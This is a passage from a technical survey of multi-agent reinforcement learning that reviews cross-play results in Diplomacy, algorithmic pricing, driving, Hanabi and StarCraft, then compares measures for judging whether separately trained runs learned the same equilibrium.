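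To take territory in Diplomacy, players usually have to support each other's moves. All units are equally strong, so one unit can't drive another out of a region without support from a second, and a support order works only if it names the exact move the attacker makes. Suppose two neighbours each have a unit beside a region held by a third player. Either could attack with the other's support. But all players reveal their orders simultaneously. If both neighbours attack, neither has support and both fail. If both give support, nobody attacks. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they can rely only on a shared habit to settle who attacks. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that each such choice may be a stable equilibrium, and that an agent used to one does badly among agents used to another.

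They trained an agent called DORA for this game without human data. A player can have more than $10^{20}$ legal actions on a turn, so in each position one neural network proposes only 50 candidate actions per player. Another estimates the value of the positions that would follow. An iterative procedure then approximates an equilibrium of that single turn. A further search looks for better replies by changing the orders of neighbouring units, and adds any it finds to the candidates. DORA mostly plays the resulting equilibrium, and trains both networks towards it.

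Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA with a different random seed. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. They ran the same kind of test with three agents based on human play. DipNet is a network trained on human games, and SearchBot adds a search for a one-turn equilibrium. The third agent started from networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play, with a human-trained network still proposing its actions during training.

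| First agent | Second agent | First alone against six of the second | Second alone against six of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA, first run | Human-started agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA, first run | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |

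The table helps to separate unequal strength from incompatibility. If two agents shared the same conventions and one played better, the better one should score above 14.3% when alone against six of the weaker. SearchBot does so against DipNet, as does the human-started agent against SearchBot. In the first three rows, however, each agent scores below 14.3% when alone against six of the other. Unequal strength alone can't explain why both DORA runs fell so far short of 14.3%, though it could explain the difference between their scores of 7.5% and 3.2%, which is about 3.5 standard errors.

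A lone agent may also score poorly because its six unfamiliar opponents create positions that never came up in training, which its networks may evaluate badly. This explanation is harder to rule out. The six copies face more familiar positions, so both runs could score poorly when alone even if they had learned similar equilibria and differed mainly in situations they seldom reached. The second run played only against the first, so its general strength is also unknown. A match against SearchBot would have helped to measure it.

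It is also uncertain whether either run is at an equilibrium. A simplified version of the algorithm has been proven to converge, but only in two-player zero-sum games. Even in a two-player variant, where that proof holds for the simplified version, an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of the games. The evidence that the two seven-player runs learned incompatible ways of playing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reached different equilibria, and Bakhtin and colleagues make the second claim cautiously.

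Two runs provide only one pair to compare. The standard errors, 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points, show how precisely the games measured these two agents and give no information about a third. Even if 95% of all pairs of runs agreed, a randomly chosen pair would disagree one time in twenty. The result therefore shows that DORA runs can disagree, but it provides little evidence of how often they do or how many different styles of play exist.

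The human-started agent gives some evidence that the starting point matters. DORA and this agent use closely related training methods, but one copy of either does very badly against six copies of the other. The longer the human-started agent trained by self-play, the worse it did against agents that play like humans. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A variant that also updated its action-proposal network during training scored 18.6% after 300,000. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that self-play moves an agent away from human conventions unless something keeps it close to them.

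The two-player variant, France against Austria, has the same map and rules, but there is nobody to ally with. DORA also learned this version from scratch, and it averaged 87% over 26 games against five leading human players, including the top-ranked one, or 78% after a correction for luck. It did this without any human conventions to rely on. But this result compares DORA with humans rather than one run with another, so it supports the role of alliances only indirectly.

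### Pricing algorithms that agree on profits but not on prices

Mismatches can also occur without alliances against a third player. Two firms that compete on price both profit from high prices, and they can sustain them in many ways. Researchers can train small pricing agents thousands of times, so the evidence from pricing games comes from many more runs.

The standard experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms repeatedly choose from 15 prices. Each uses tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated long-run value for each price after each of the 225 possible combinations of last period's prices. Exploration fades gradually, and a session ends once both firms' preferred choices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Although the firms have identical algorithms, costs and demand, their sessions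 end in several patterns. In the table, a profit gain of 0 means the firms earn the one-shot equilibrium profit, and 1 means they earn what a single monopolist would.

| Final pattern | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Share of these sessions in Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge the same constant price | 27.7% | 0.866 | 68.6% |
| Constant prices that differ between firms | 36.6% | 0.855 | 66.1% |
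| Prices repeat every two periods | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| Prices repeat in a longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |

Two randomly chosen sessions have only about a 28% chance of being in the same group, and even sessions in the same group may settle on different prices. Comparing profits alone would not reveal which group a session is in, because profits are similar in all four. Only about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, even by a test that checks just the situations the firms actually reach. In the others, at least one firm could have done better with a different strategy, though the average loss was small.

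Later work has found similar variety in other versions of the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), firms can see demand change from period to period. At one intermediate setting for how much the firms value the future, some sessions end in a counter-cyclical pricing pattern and many others in a symmetric, rigid one. Profits stay between 65% and 90% of the best collusive outcome across the learning settings tested. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical analysis of Q-learning firms, offers one reason such differences persist. Once experimentation ends, the firms keep to a fixed set of prices.

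Runs also vary when pricing agents use neural networks instead of tables. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) trained such agents, and they learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, but only in a subset of runs. The runs differed in whether the agents colluded at all, as well as in how they colluded.

Cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, shows how much the differences between runs matter. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, then fixed the agents' strategies and gave them new partners from other runs. On their index of average price, where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price, original partners averaged 0.669 and new partners 0.134, a fall of 80%. Many of the new pairs were at the lowest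 available price and the rest were spread over a range of higher prices, so 0.134 isn't a typical outcome.

Earlier re-matching tests gave similar results. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents with partners they had not trained with and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a test in which Eschenbaum and co-authors turned learning off in a market with 20 prices and paired agents from runs that differed only in their seeds. On average, these pairs returned to roughly competitive prices. But when each agent could remember only its own last price, not its rival's, collusion survived the change of partner.

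The collapse is striking because the original pairs look so alike from the outside. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one firm to undercut for a single period, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 of them both firms later returned to their previous pattern. In 914 pairs, each pair's fixed strategies lead to the same pattern from any starting prices. A description such as "high prices, a price war after a cut, then recovery" therefore fits nearly every run. But an agent usually can't reproduce this behaviour with a new partner, because its table is tuned to the exact prices its original partner charges in reply.

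These patterns are different resting points of the learning process, but almost none are equilibria. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible reply to each fixed strategy and found that in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs at least one agent could do better, by 17.5% on average. The earlier study found far more equilibria, in half of all sessions, but the two studies use different stopping rules and measures, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute the earlier figure.

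Pairing a learned pricing agent with a different type of agent also prevents coordination. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) put a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in a market with a Q-learning agent. The Q-learner had stopped learning in ten runs and was still learning in another ten. All 20 runs had the same outcome, in that none reached sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learner didn't respond.

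### Driving agents whose partners are interchangeable

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They first trained a network to imitate human drivers in one city, then had copies of it learn by self-play in a simulator built from another city's map. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the network from moving far from its original imitation of human driving.

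Each transfer between cities was trained with five seeds, and all 25 pairings were tested, five within a run and 20 between runs. The tests were repeated at many saved stages of training. At the most successful stage of the transfer from Boston to Singapore, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time, both with partners from their own run and with partners from other runs. Across 48 such comparisons in three transfers, the two averages differed by at most half a percentage point.

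At one stage of the transfer from Singapore to Boston, the success rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, but the average was 78.3% both within and between runs. The driving agents therefore differed in skill but were still compatible, unlike the two DORA runs, which were incompatible regardless of any difference in skill.

This is a limited test of conventions, because the recorded scenes used for evaluation last nine seconds and typically contain about three vehicles. After training for Singapore, cars failed to reach their goals in 7.7% of cases, mostly because time ran out, and collisions played a part in only 0.7% of cases. Even if unfamiliar partners had doubled the collisions, the success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Some interaction matters, since the success rate dropped when the other cars replayed recorded human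 journeys and didn't react. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues suggest that their agents expect other cars to give way as they would. But most cars in most scenes have little to negotiate, so the close match is better evidence of compatibility in light traffic than at a crowded junction.

The design also limits how far the runs can diverge. All runs for a given city pair start from the same imitation network, and only the part that estimates future reward starts afresh. The runs are therefore less independent than runs with random starting policies, and they probably begin in the same basin. The penalty then keeps them close to their shared starting point. The map also specifies the direction of traffic, so the agents don't have to invent a rule about which side to drive on. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues credit the agreement to the shared human starting point and the penalty, which is plausible.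 Some of their other runs learned from scratch without human data and reached a success rate of about 99%. Cross-play between such runs would test the explanation directly.

### Common and rare conventions in Hanabi

A measure of agreement for a whole game can hide that runs agree in some situations and not in others. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows this. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and try to play cards in ascending order on five coloured stacks, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of their cards have a given colour or number. Skilled players make each hint mean more than it literally states. For example, a colour hint can mean "play this card now".

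*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures this additional meaning. For each card played, it calculates the chance that the card would fail, given only what the hints literally revealed and the cards in view. It then subtracts the actual failure rate. If the cards played should fail 40% of the time but fail only 1% of the time, the difference is 39 percentage points, and shared conventions are the likely reason.

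They applied this to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method with several levels, using five seeds per level. Agents at level 1 learn to take earlier actions at face value, and each later level learns to interpret actions as the previous level would have meant them. At level 5, the most common convention was to play a card immediately after a colour hint, which accounted for 40.4% of all plays. Those plays had a literal failure probability of 41.1% but failed only 0.8% of the time.

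The five runs at each level agreed closely on frequent conventions like this one. Where they differed by more than chance in these common situations, the extra variation had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points. The large differences were all in situations that made up less than 1% of plays. In one at level 5, after a repeated colour hint, the measure ranged from 31.5 to 52.4 percentage points across runs. In another, at level 4, it ranged from 18.1 to 47.8.

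Equal scores on this measure don't prove that two runs learned the same convention. One run could use a hint to mean "play your newest card" and another to mean "play your oldest", and both would avoid the same number of failures. Results from mixed games make such a difference less likely here. Fukushima and Puphal paired each of the five level-4 agents with each of the five level-5 agents for 200 games. These pairs averaged 23.80 points with a standard deviation of 0.30, close to the 24.16 that level-5 agents score with themselves. Agents that disagreed about the meaning of common hints could hardly have scored so well.

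The agreement depends on the training method as much as on Hanabi. In earlier research, the Hanabi challenge of 2020, agents from ordinary self-play scored well together but failed with partners trained separately. Off-belief learning limits which conventions can arise, because each level builds on the one below and the first starts with literal meanings. It also seems to make all runs miss a useful convention called a finesse, in which experienced human players hint about one card to tell a partner to play a different one. Humans played a card just after a colour hint to another card in 2.64% of their plays, compared with 0.28% for the level-5 agents.

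### Teams with a single shared reward

In fully cooperative tasks the players have no conflicting interests, so any loss in cross-play must come from failed coordination or a difference in skill. In an earlier study, *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) trained teams for battles in the video game StarCraft II and for a task in which three predators chase a prey. They used five learning algorithms with five seeds each, then built mixed teams from two runs of the same algorithm. Overall, agents that had trained together scored higher than agents that hadn't.

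This doesn't establish how common the problem is, because Wang, Durugkar and colleagues selected tasks in which the choice of seed made a significant difference. They wanted diverse partners for a different experiment, so they dropped four tasks where it didn't, including two StarCraft battles between equal numbers of marines. Agents from different runs evidently worked together reasonably well in those four tasks.

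Their results for mixtures of different algorithms also depend heavily on the task. Two of the algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, averaged returns of 23.3 and 10.6 in the predator task when each used only its own agents, but mixed teams averaged 2.7. In a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, both algorithms averaged 19.9 with their own agents, and mixed teams averaged 18.6. The agents in these mixed teams differ in algorithm as well as seed.

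### What separates the cases

The two team tasks differ in how exactly the agents have to match. The predators get the main reward only if at least two of them touch the prey in the same time step, so a predator that expects its partner to approach from another direction may earn almost nothing. In a battle, ten marines that disagree about which enemy to shoot first still do damage. Diplomacy resembles the predator task, since a support order for the wrong move is worthless. The Q-learning firms also need a close match, because each firm's reply depends on both firms' exact prices. When agents could remember only their own last price, agents trained in separate runs had less to disagree about, which may be why collusion survived re-matching.

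Symmetry between the options affects how likely a mismatch is, not how much harm it does. Two runs agree half the time on a single choice like which side of the road to use, but the chance that they agree on ten such independent choices is one in 1,024. Runs should agree more often when one option has a built-in advantage, as may be the case with the colour-hint rule in Hanabi. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that even level-1 agents tend to give hints about playable cards, and if so, every run at the next level can build on the same regularity. In situations that rarely come up, a run has fewer examples to learn from and loses less by settling on an unusual rule, which would explain why the differences are concentrated there.

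The number of players matters less than it might seem. Two pricing agents fail when they haven't trained together, while ten marines trained by different algorithms cooperate fairly well. In Diplomacy, going from two players to seven matters mainly because some players can then benefit by working together, so wrong expectations about a partner hurt a player's results.

Human data can give separate runs a common starting point, and maps, rules or memory limits can leave fewer choices to chance. The driving experiment combines several of these influences with light traffic, so we can't tell which of them produced the agreement. Human data also has a limited effect if training can move the agent away from it, as happened with the Diplomacy agent that started from human data. That agent had only one main version, so we don't know whether two runs from the same human start would have stayed compatible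 with each other as both drifted away from human play.

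## How can two learned solutions be compared?

Besides cross-play, researchers compare runs by their parameters, policies, payoffs and learning rules. These comparisons can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same two runs. Chicken is a small enough game to try every comparison. Suppose driver 1 learns to swerve and driver 2 learns to go straight in run A, and they learn the reverse in run B.

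### Distance between parameters

The most direct comparison takes the two lists of parameters and calculates the ordinary distance between them:

$$\|\theta^A - \theta^B\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (\theta^A_k - \theta^B_k)^2}.$$

Suppose each driver has one parameter, the log-odds $\theta$ of swerving, and so swerves with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If run A stops at (5, −5) and run B at (−5, 5), then one driver in each run swerves 99.3% of the time, and the distance between the two runs' parameters is 14.1.

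That number is hard to interpret because equal distances can correspond to very different changes in behaviour. If run A trains for longer and reaches (7, −7), it moves 2.8, but neither driver's probability of swerving changes by more than 0.006. If one driver's log-odds instead rose by 2.8 from 0, its probability of swerving would rise from 0.5 to 0.94.

Comparing parameters is also unreliable for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the network's output. In a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, the size Willi and colleagues use in several of their games, the hidden units can be reordered in about $9 \times 10^{39}$ ways without changing the function the network computes. If two networks have the same design, a large distance between their parameters is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently,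 although a distance of zero does show that they are identical.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) divides similarity measures into those that compare networks' outputs and those that compare the activity of their inner layers. According to the survey, each kind gives only a partial view. In a game, comparing outputs is usually more informative because other players encounter only an agent's actions.

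### Divergence between policies

Three standard measures compare the probabilities, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that two policies give to the actions in one situation:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a) - \pi'(a)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi'(a)},$$

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + \pi').$$

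Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) depends on which policy comes first, and is infinite if the first policy sometimes takes an action that the second never takes. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) does not depend on their order and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

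If each driver's choice is certain but differs between the two runs, all three measures are at their maximum for both drivers. Total variation is 1, KL is infinite and Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.69. Real training stops short of certainty, and KL then depends heavily on how close to certainty it gets. If a driver swerves with probability 0.99 in one run and 0.01 in the other, KL is 4.5. At 0.999 and 0.001 it is 6.9, although the driver behaves almost the same way. Total variation rises only from 0.98 to 0.998.

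In games with more than one situation, these measures also need a rule for averaging across situations. For example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in only one of the five situations in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. If we count all five equally, their average total variation is 0.2. If we count only the situations that arise when each strategy plays against a copy of itself, the average is 0. The 0 correctly describes how the two strategies behave together, but only the 0.2 reflects that a single mistake could lead them to behave differently.

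The situations that matter for predicting how an agent will do with a new partner are those that the pair reaches. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) measured similarity in these situations by having an agent play with a new partner and counting how often the agent's training partner would have chosen the same action as the new one. They trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play algorithms and tested all 900 ordered pairings of the 30 agents over 10,000 games each. The correlation between this similarity and the score was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the algorithm. The pairings include each agent with itself, which probably raises the correlation somewhat, because the similarity is then 1 by definition and the score is usually high.

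A difference between policies can also be harmless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Two teams divide the work the same way but walk different routes around the counters. Under measures like KL, the teams' policies count as entirely different, even though a cook from one team could join the other without any loss.

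### Payoffs and exploitability

The total payoff is 0 in both Chicken runs, since one driver gets 1 and the other −1. It is also 0 when both drivers swerve, which is not an equilibrium, so two runs can have equal totals without both reaching an equilibrium. The individual payoffs are more informative, since driver 1 gets −1 in run A and +1 in run B.

Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium in terms of what the players could gain. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a version called NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching alone to its best reply:

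$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right].$$

NashConv is zero at every Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Both Chicken runs score 0, while both drivers swerving scores 2 and both going straight scores 198. NashConv can therefore show that each run reached an equilibrium, but not that they reached the same one. In large games nobody can calculate the best reply exactly, so researchers usually train an opponent to exploit the agent. Its gain is a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could gain.

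### Cross-play

Lanctot and colleagues also introduced an early form of the cross-play matrix. They trained the same pair of agents several times with different seeds, then had player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every run. Each row of the matrix is player 1's run and each column is player 2's, so the diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells the cross-play scores.

They summarized the results with the proportional loss, $(\bar D - \bar O)/\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it. In a game where agents tag each other with light beams, the loss was 34% on a small map and 72% on one where the agents could see less. In a game of collecting apples it was 0.3%, presumably because the agents had little need to coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gave cross-play its current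 name. Later work often reports the plain difference, $\bar D - \bar O$, known as the self-play-cross-play gap.

With payoffs for both drivers, the matrix for Chicken is:

| | Driver 2 from run A (straight) | Driver 2 from run B (swerves) |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 from run A (swerves)** | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 from run B (straight)** | −100, −100 | +1, −1 |

Each driver averages 0 in self-play and −50 in cross-play, a gap of 50. The proportional loss is undefined here because it would require dividing by zero. Even when it is defined, adding the same constant to every payoff changes it, while the gap and how anyone should play stay the same.

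The average of −50 describes neither mixed pairing. One ends in a crash, and the other leaves driver 1 from run A better off than with its original partner. The policies differ completely in both pairings, so their similarity alone couldn't predict which would crash. In general-sum games, it therefore helps to report a separate matrix for each player, as Lanctot and colleagues recommend, and to look at individual cells as well as averages.

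Cross-play can reveal differences that don't show up in self-play scores. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained agents to play two-player Hanabi under two settings that differed only in how strongly training encouraged random choices. Agents trained under one setting averaged 24.51 points in self-play but 15.45 in cross-play, while those trained under the other averaged 24.48 and 24.45.

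A high cross-play score doesn't prove that two runs found the same equilibrium. For instance, runs that reach different fair equilibria of the Ultimatum game get the same payoffs with each other as in self-play. A low score can come from either different conventions or weak play.

A third cause is sabotage. Researchers sometimes reward agents for low cross-play scores to produce varied partners, and Sarkar and colleagues describe what can happen as a result. A cook might leave a plate in an odd place at the start, continue normally if its partner picks the plate up, and ruin the game otherwise. Two teams that cook in nearly the same way would then look incompatible. Ordinary independent training doesn't reward low cross-play scores, but a grim-trigger agent can produce a similar result by punishing a partner forever after one unexpected move.

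### Cosine similarity between update functions

The measures so far compare what agents learned. Another approach compares how they learn. An update function $f$ takes all the players' current parameters $\theta$ and returns the next change to them, so researchers can compare two such functions at the same $\theta$ by the angle between their outputs:

$$\cos\bigl(f(\theta), g(\theta)\bigr) = \frac{f(\theta) \cdot g(\theta)}{\|f(\theta)\|\,\|g(\theta)\|}.$$

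Willi and colleagues average this over parameters drawn uniformly from a chosen region. They use a range of −1 to 1 for each parameter in games with simple polynomial payoffs, and −7 to 7 where the parameters are log-odds, which covers nearly all probabilities.

Two runs can have the same update function and still learn different equilibria. If both Chicken runs used plain gradient ascent, the cosine similarity between their update functions is 1 everywhere, yet they ended at opposite equilibria because they started in different basins.

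Small differences in direction can also lead two rules to different equilibria. In Stag Hunt, gradient ascent started at (0.5, 0.95) reaches hare and replicator dynamics reach stag, although the two rules have a cosine similarity of 0.79 at that point. Cosine similarity ignores the size of an update, so two rules that step in the same direction have a similarity of 1 even if one takes steps ten times as large, overshoots and never settles.

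The average also depends on the region sampled. In one of the polynomial games, with a parameter $x$ for one player and $y$ for the other, Willi and colleagues found two different solutions to their equations for update functions. The first changes both parameters by $-2(x+y+1)$, and the second changes both by $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-2)$. Because each solution changes the two parameters equally, the cosine is 1 where the formulas have the same sign and −1 where they have opposite signs, which happens when $x+y$ is between −1 and 2.

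That band covers seven eighths of the square from −1 to 1, so the average cosine there is $1/8 - 7/8 = -0.75$. In the square from −7 to 7, it covers about 20%, and the average is +0.60. The same two functions therefore look nearly opposite in the smaller square and fairly similar in the larger one. The most useful region for comparing them is usually the one that training passes through.

### Swapping the players' names

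In Chicken, the names "driver 1" and "driver 2" are arbitrary. If we swap them in run B, its result becomes (swerve, straight), as in run A.

| Measure | Runs A and B | After swapping the names in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance, with log-odds of ±5 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Total variation, each driver | 1 | 0 |
| KL divergence, each driver | infinite | 0 |
| JS divergence, each driver | 0.69 | 0 |
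| Difference in total payoff | 0 | 0 |
| NashConv of each run | 0 | 0 |
| Self-play-cross-play gap, each driver | 50 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of the update functions | 1 | 1 |

A relabelling has to leave the game unchanged. Forkel and colleagues define a symmetry of a cooperative game as a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that preserves the starting probabilities, the effects of actions and the rewards. Swapping players requires that their payoffs swap too, so that $u_1(a, b) = u_2(b, a)$ for all actions $a$ and $b$. Chicken meets this condition, but the Ultimatum game doesn't because the proposer and responder have different choices.

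Even a valid relabelling is appropriate only for some questions. If the question is what kind of outcome training produces, the two Chicken runs agree, because in both one driver gives way and the other doesn't. But if the drivers belong to different companies, the names matter, because they determine which company gets 1 and which gets −1.

The names also matter if agents from the two runs are going to meet. Forkel and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which both players receive the same payoff:

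$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

In self-play, always choosing the first action gives 2, and so does always choosing the second. Swapping the action labels turns one convention into the other, but two agents that follow different conventions get −2 together. Someone who has seen both runs can match up the labels afterwards, but the agents can't do this while they play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of coordination with strangers as one where the parties may agree on a learning rule in advance but not on a random seed, so they can't agree on which of two symmetric conventions to follow.

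It is also safer to decide which relabellings to allow before looking at the results. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them, and picking the best match out of 120 will show some similarity even between unrelated policies.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose $n$ independent runs all reach the same equilibrium. If training reaches some other equilibrium with probability $r$, the chance that all $n$ runs missed it is

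$$(1-r)^n.$$

Setting $(1-r)^n$ to 0.05 gives $r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the largest probability of another equilibrium that $n$ agreeing runs cannot rule out at 95% confidence. For five runs it is about 45%, so all five could agree even if another equilibrium turns up in 40% of runs. Ten runs rule out only alternatives with a probability above about 26%, and 20 runs those above 14%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 agreeing runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Willi and colleagues compared update functions across five training runs.

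The calculation applies only to the procedure that produced the runs. If every run starts from the same pretrained network, their agreement isn't evidence about runs that start elsewhere. The calculation also works only if researchers can tell the equilibria apart. In Chicken, the two pure equilibria have the same total payoff, so 200 runs with equal totals wouldn't show that the game has only one equilibrium.

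### Pairs that share a run

Cross-play doesn't solve the problem of small samples, even though the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of runs. Eight runs give 28 pairs, but these aren't independent observations, because if one run learned an unusual convention, all seven of its pairs score worse. Hu and colleagues also report a cross-play average that leaves out the worst agent, which shows how much a single run can affect the result.

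The usual practice is to average all the cells off the diagonal, and to calculate the standard error as though each cell were a separate sample. Forkel and colleagues point out that the average itself is unbiased but the standard error isn't. They propose using each run only once. For a two-player game, this means training $2m$ runs and dividing them into $m$ separate pairs with cross-play scores $X_1, \dots, X_m$. The estimates are then

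$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m X_j, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^m (X_j - \hat\mu)^2,$$

and the standard error is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Each $X_j$ is itself the average of two matches, so that each run supplies player 1 once and player 2 once.

Suppose 90% of runs learn one convention and 10% learn another, and a pair of runs scores 1 if their conventions match and 0 if they don't. The true average score is 0.82. With eight runs, the average over all pairs is typically off by about 0.17, but the usual standard error formula, which treats the pairs as independent, gives only about 0.05. If the eight runs are instead split into four pairs with no runs in common, the average is typically off by about 0.19, and the formula reflects that.

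The full matrix therefore gives a slightly better average but a much worse error bar. A researcher could keep the full average and estimate its error by resampling whole runs instead of cells. If all eight runs happen to agree, which occurs 43% of the time in this example, both approaches estimate zero error because every score is 1. The $(1-r)^n$ calculation is then a better guide.

Separate pairs require a lot of computation when each run takes days. Forkel and colleagues themselves used the usual formula for their main Hanabi results, partly to match earlier work and partly because a single run took more than 40 hours.

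### Different implementations of one algorithm

Runs that differ only in their seeds share all their code, but two teams that implement the same published method will make different choices about details the description leaves open, and those choices could lead to different conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this for Other-Play, a method designed to make separately trained agents compatible. They used Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi for such tests.

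They created 22 implementations by varying details such as the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. With eight seeds each, this gave 176 policies. They dropped 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5, and compared the cross-play scores of the other 11:

| Pairs of runs | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
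|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Changing the implementation made almost no difference beyond the effect of changing the seed. Wolski and colleagues conclude that the less demanding test with different seeds is a reasonable substitute for the fuller one, at least for Other-Play.

They also found that scores often fell into several clusters, as would happen if each run learned one of a few conventions. Few pairs may therefore score close to the average, and an experiment with eight seeds can easily miss a cluster.

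In one implementation, three of the eight runs were much weaker than the rest. These weak runs take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, or 64%, and the expected share is the same with four separate pairs. This contradicts Wolski and colleagues' argument that the usual scheme gives weak runs a disproportionate number of pairings. The benefit of separate pairs is a more accurate error bar.

The study covers one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method, as Wolski and colleagues acknowledge. A single team also wrote all the variants by changing settings in shared code, which doesn't reproduce how separate teams might misread the method's description or interpret it differently. Because half the implementations were too weak to keep, the result applies only to teams that get the method working well. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a real gap of a few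 tenths of a point.

Another test is to pair agents trained with different algorithms. They may score lower or higher than agents trained with the same algorithm from different seeds. In Yu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, agents trained with an algorithm called SAD averaged 14.1 points with SAD agents from other seeds and 11.3 with agents from the other two algorithms. Agents trained with another algorithm, VDN, averaged only 7.7 with VDN agents from other seeds but 10.0 with agents from other algorithms.

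Runs can also disagree when the average cross-play payoff is the same within and across implementations. Suppose every implementation of a learning algorithm for Chicken reached each pure equilibrium half the time. Cross-play would then average −25 per driver both within and across implementations, and a quarter of all pairings would end in a crash.

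## What is a consistent update function, and why can there be more than one?

Runs that use gradient ascent all share one update function. In opponent shaping, an agent accounts for how its own policy will change what the other player learns, so its update function depends on the other player's. If both players do this, the two functions must together satisfy a pair of equations. Like the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, these equations can have several solutions.

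### Anticipating the other player's next step

In a differentiable game, each player controls a list of real numbers, called its parameters, and tries to minimise a loss, which is the negative of its payoff. With two players, the parameters are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the losses are $L^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $L^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition that requires only that the losses can be differentiated twice.

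A naive learner does gradient descent on its own loss:

$$\Delta\theta_1 = -\alpha \nabla_1 L^1(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\nabla_1$ is the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$. This treats the other player's parameters as fixed, although the other player is changing them at the same time. Letcher and colleagues show how badly this can go with the losses $L^1 = xy$ and $L^2 = -xy$, where one player controls $x$ and the other $y$. The only equilibrium is at (0, 0), but each pair of steps multiplies the squared distance from it by $1 + \alpha^2$, so the players spiral outwards however small the steps are.

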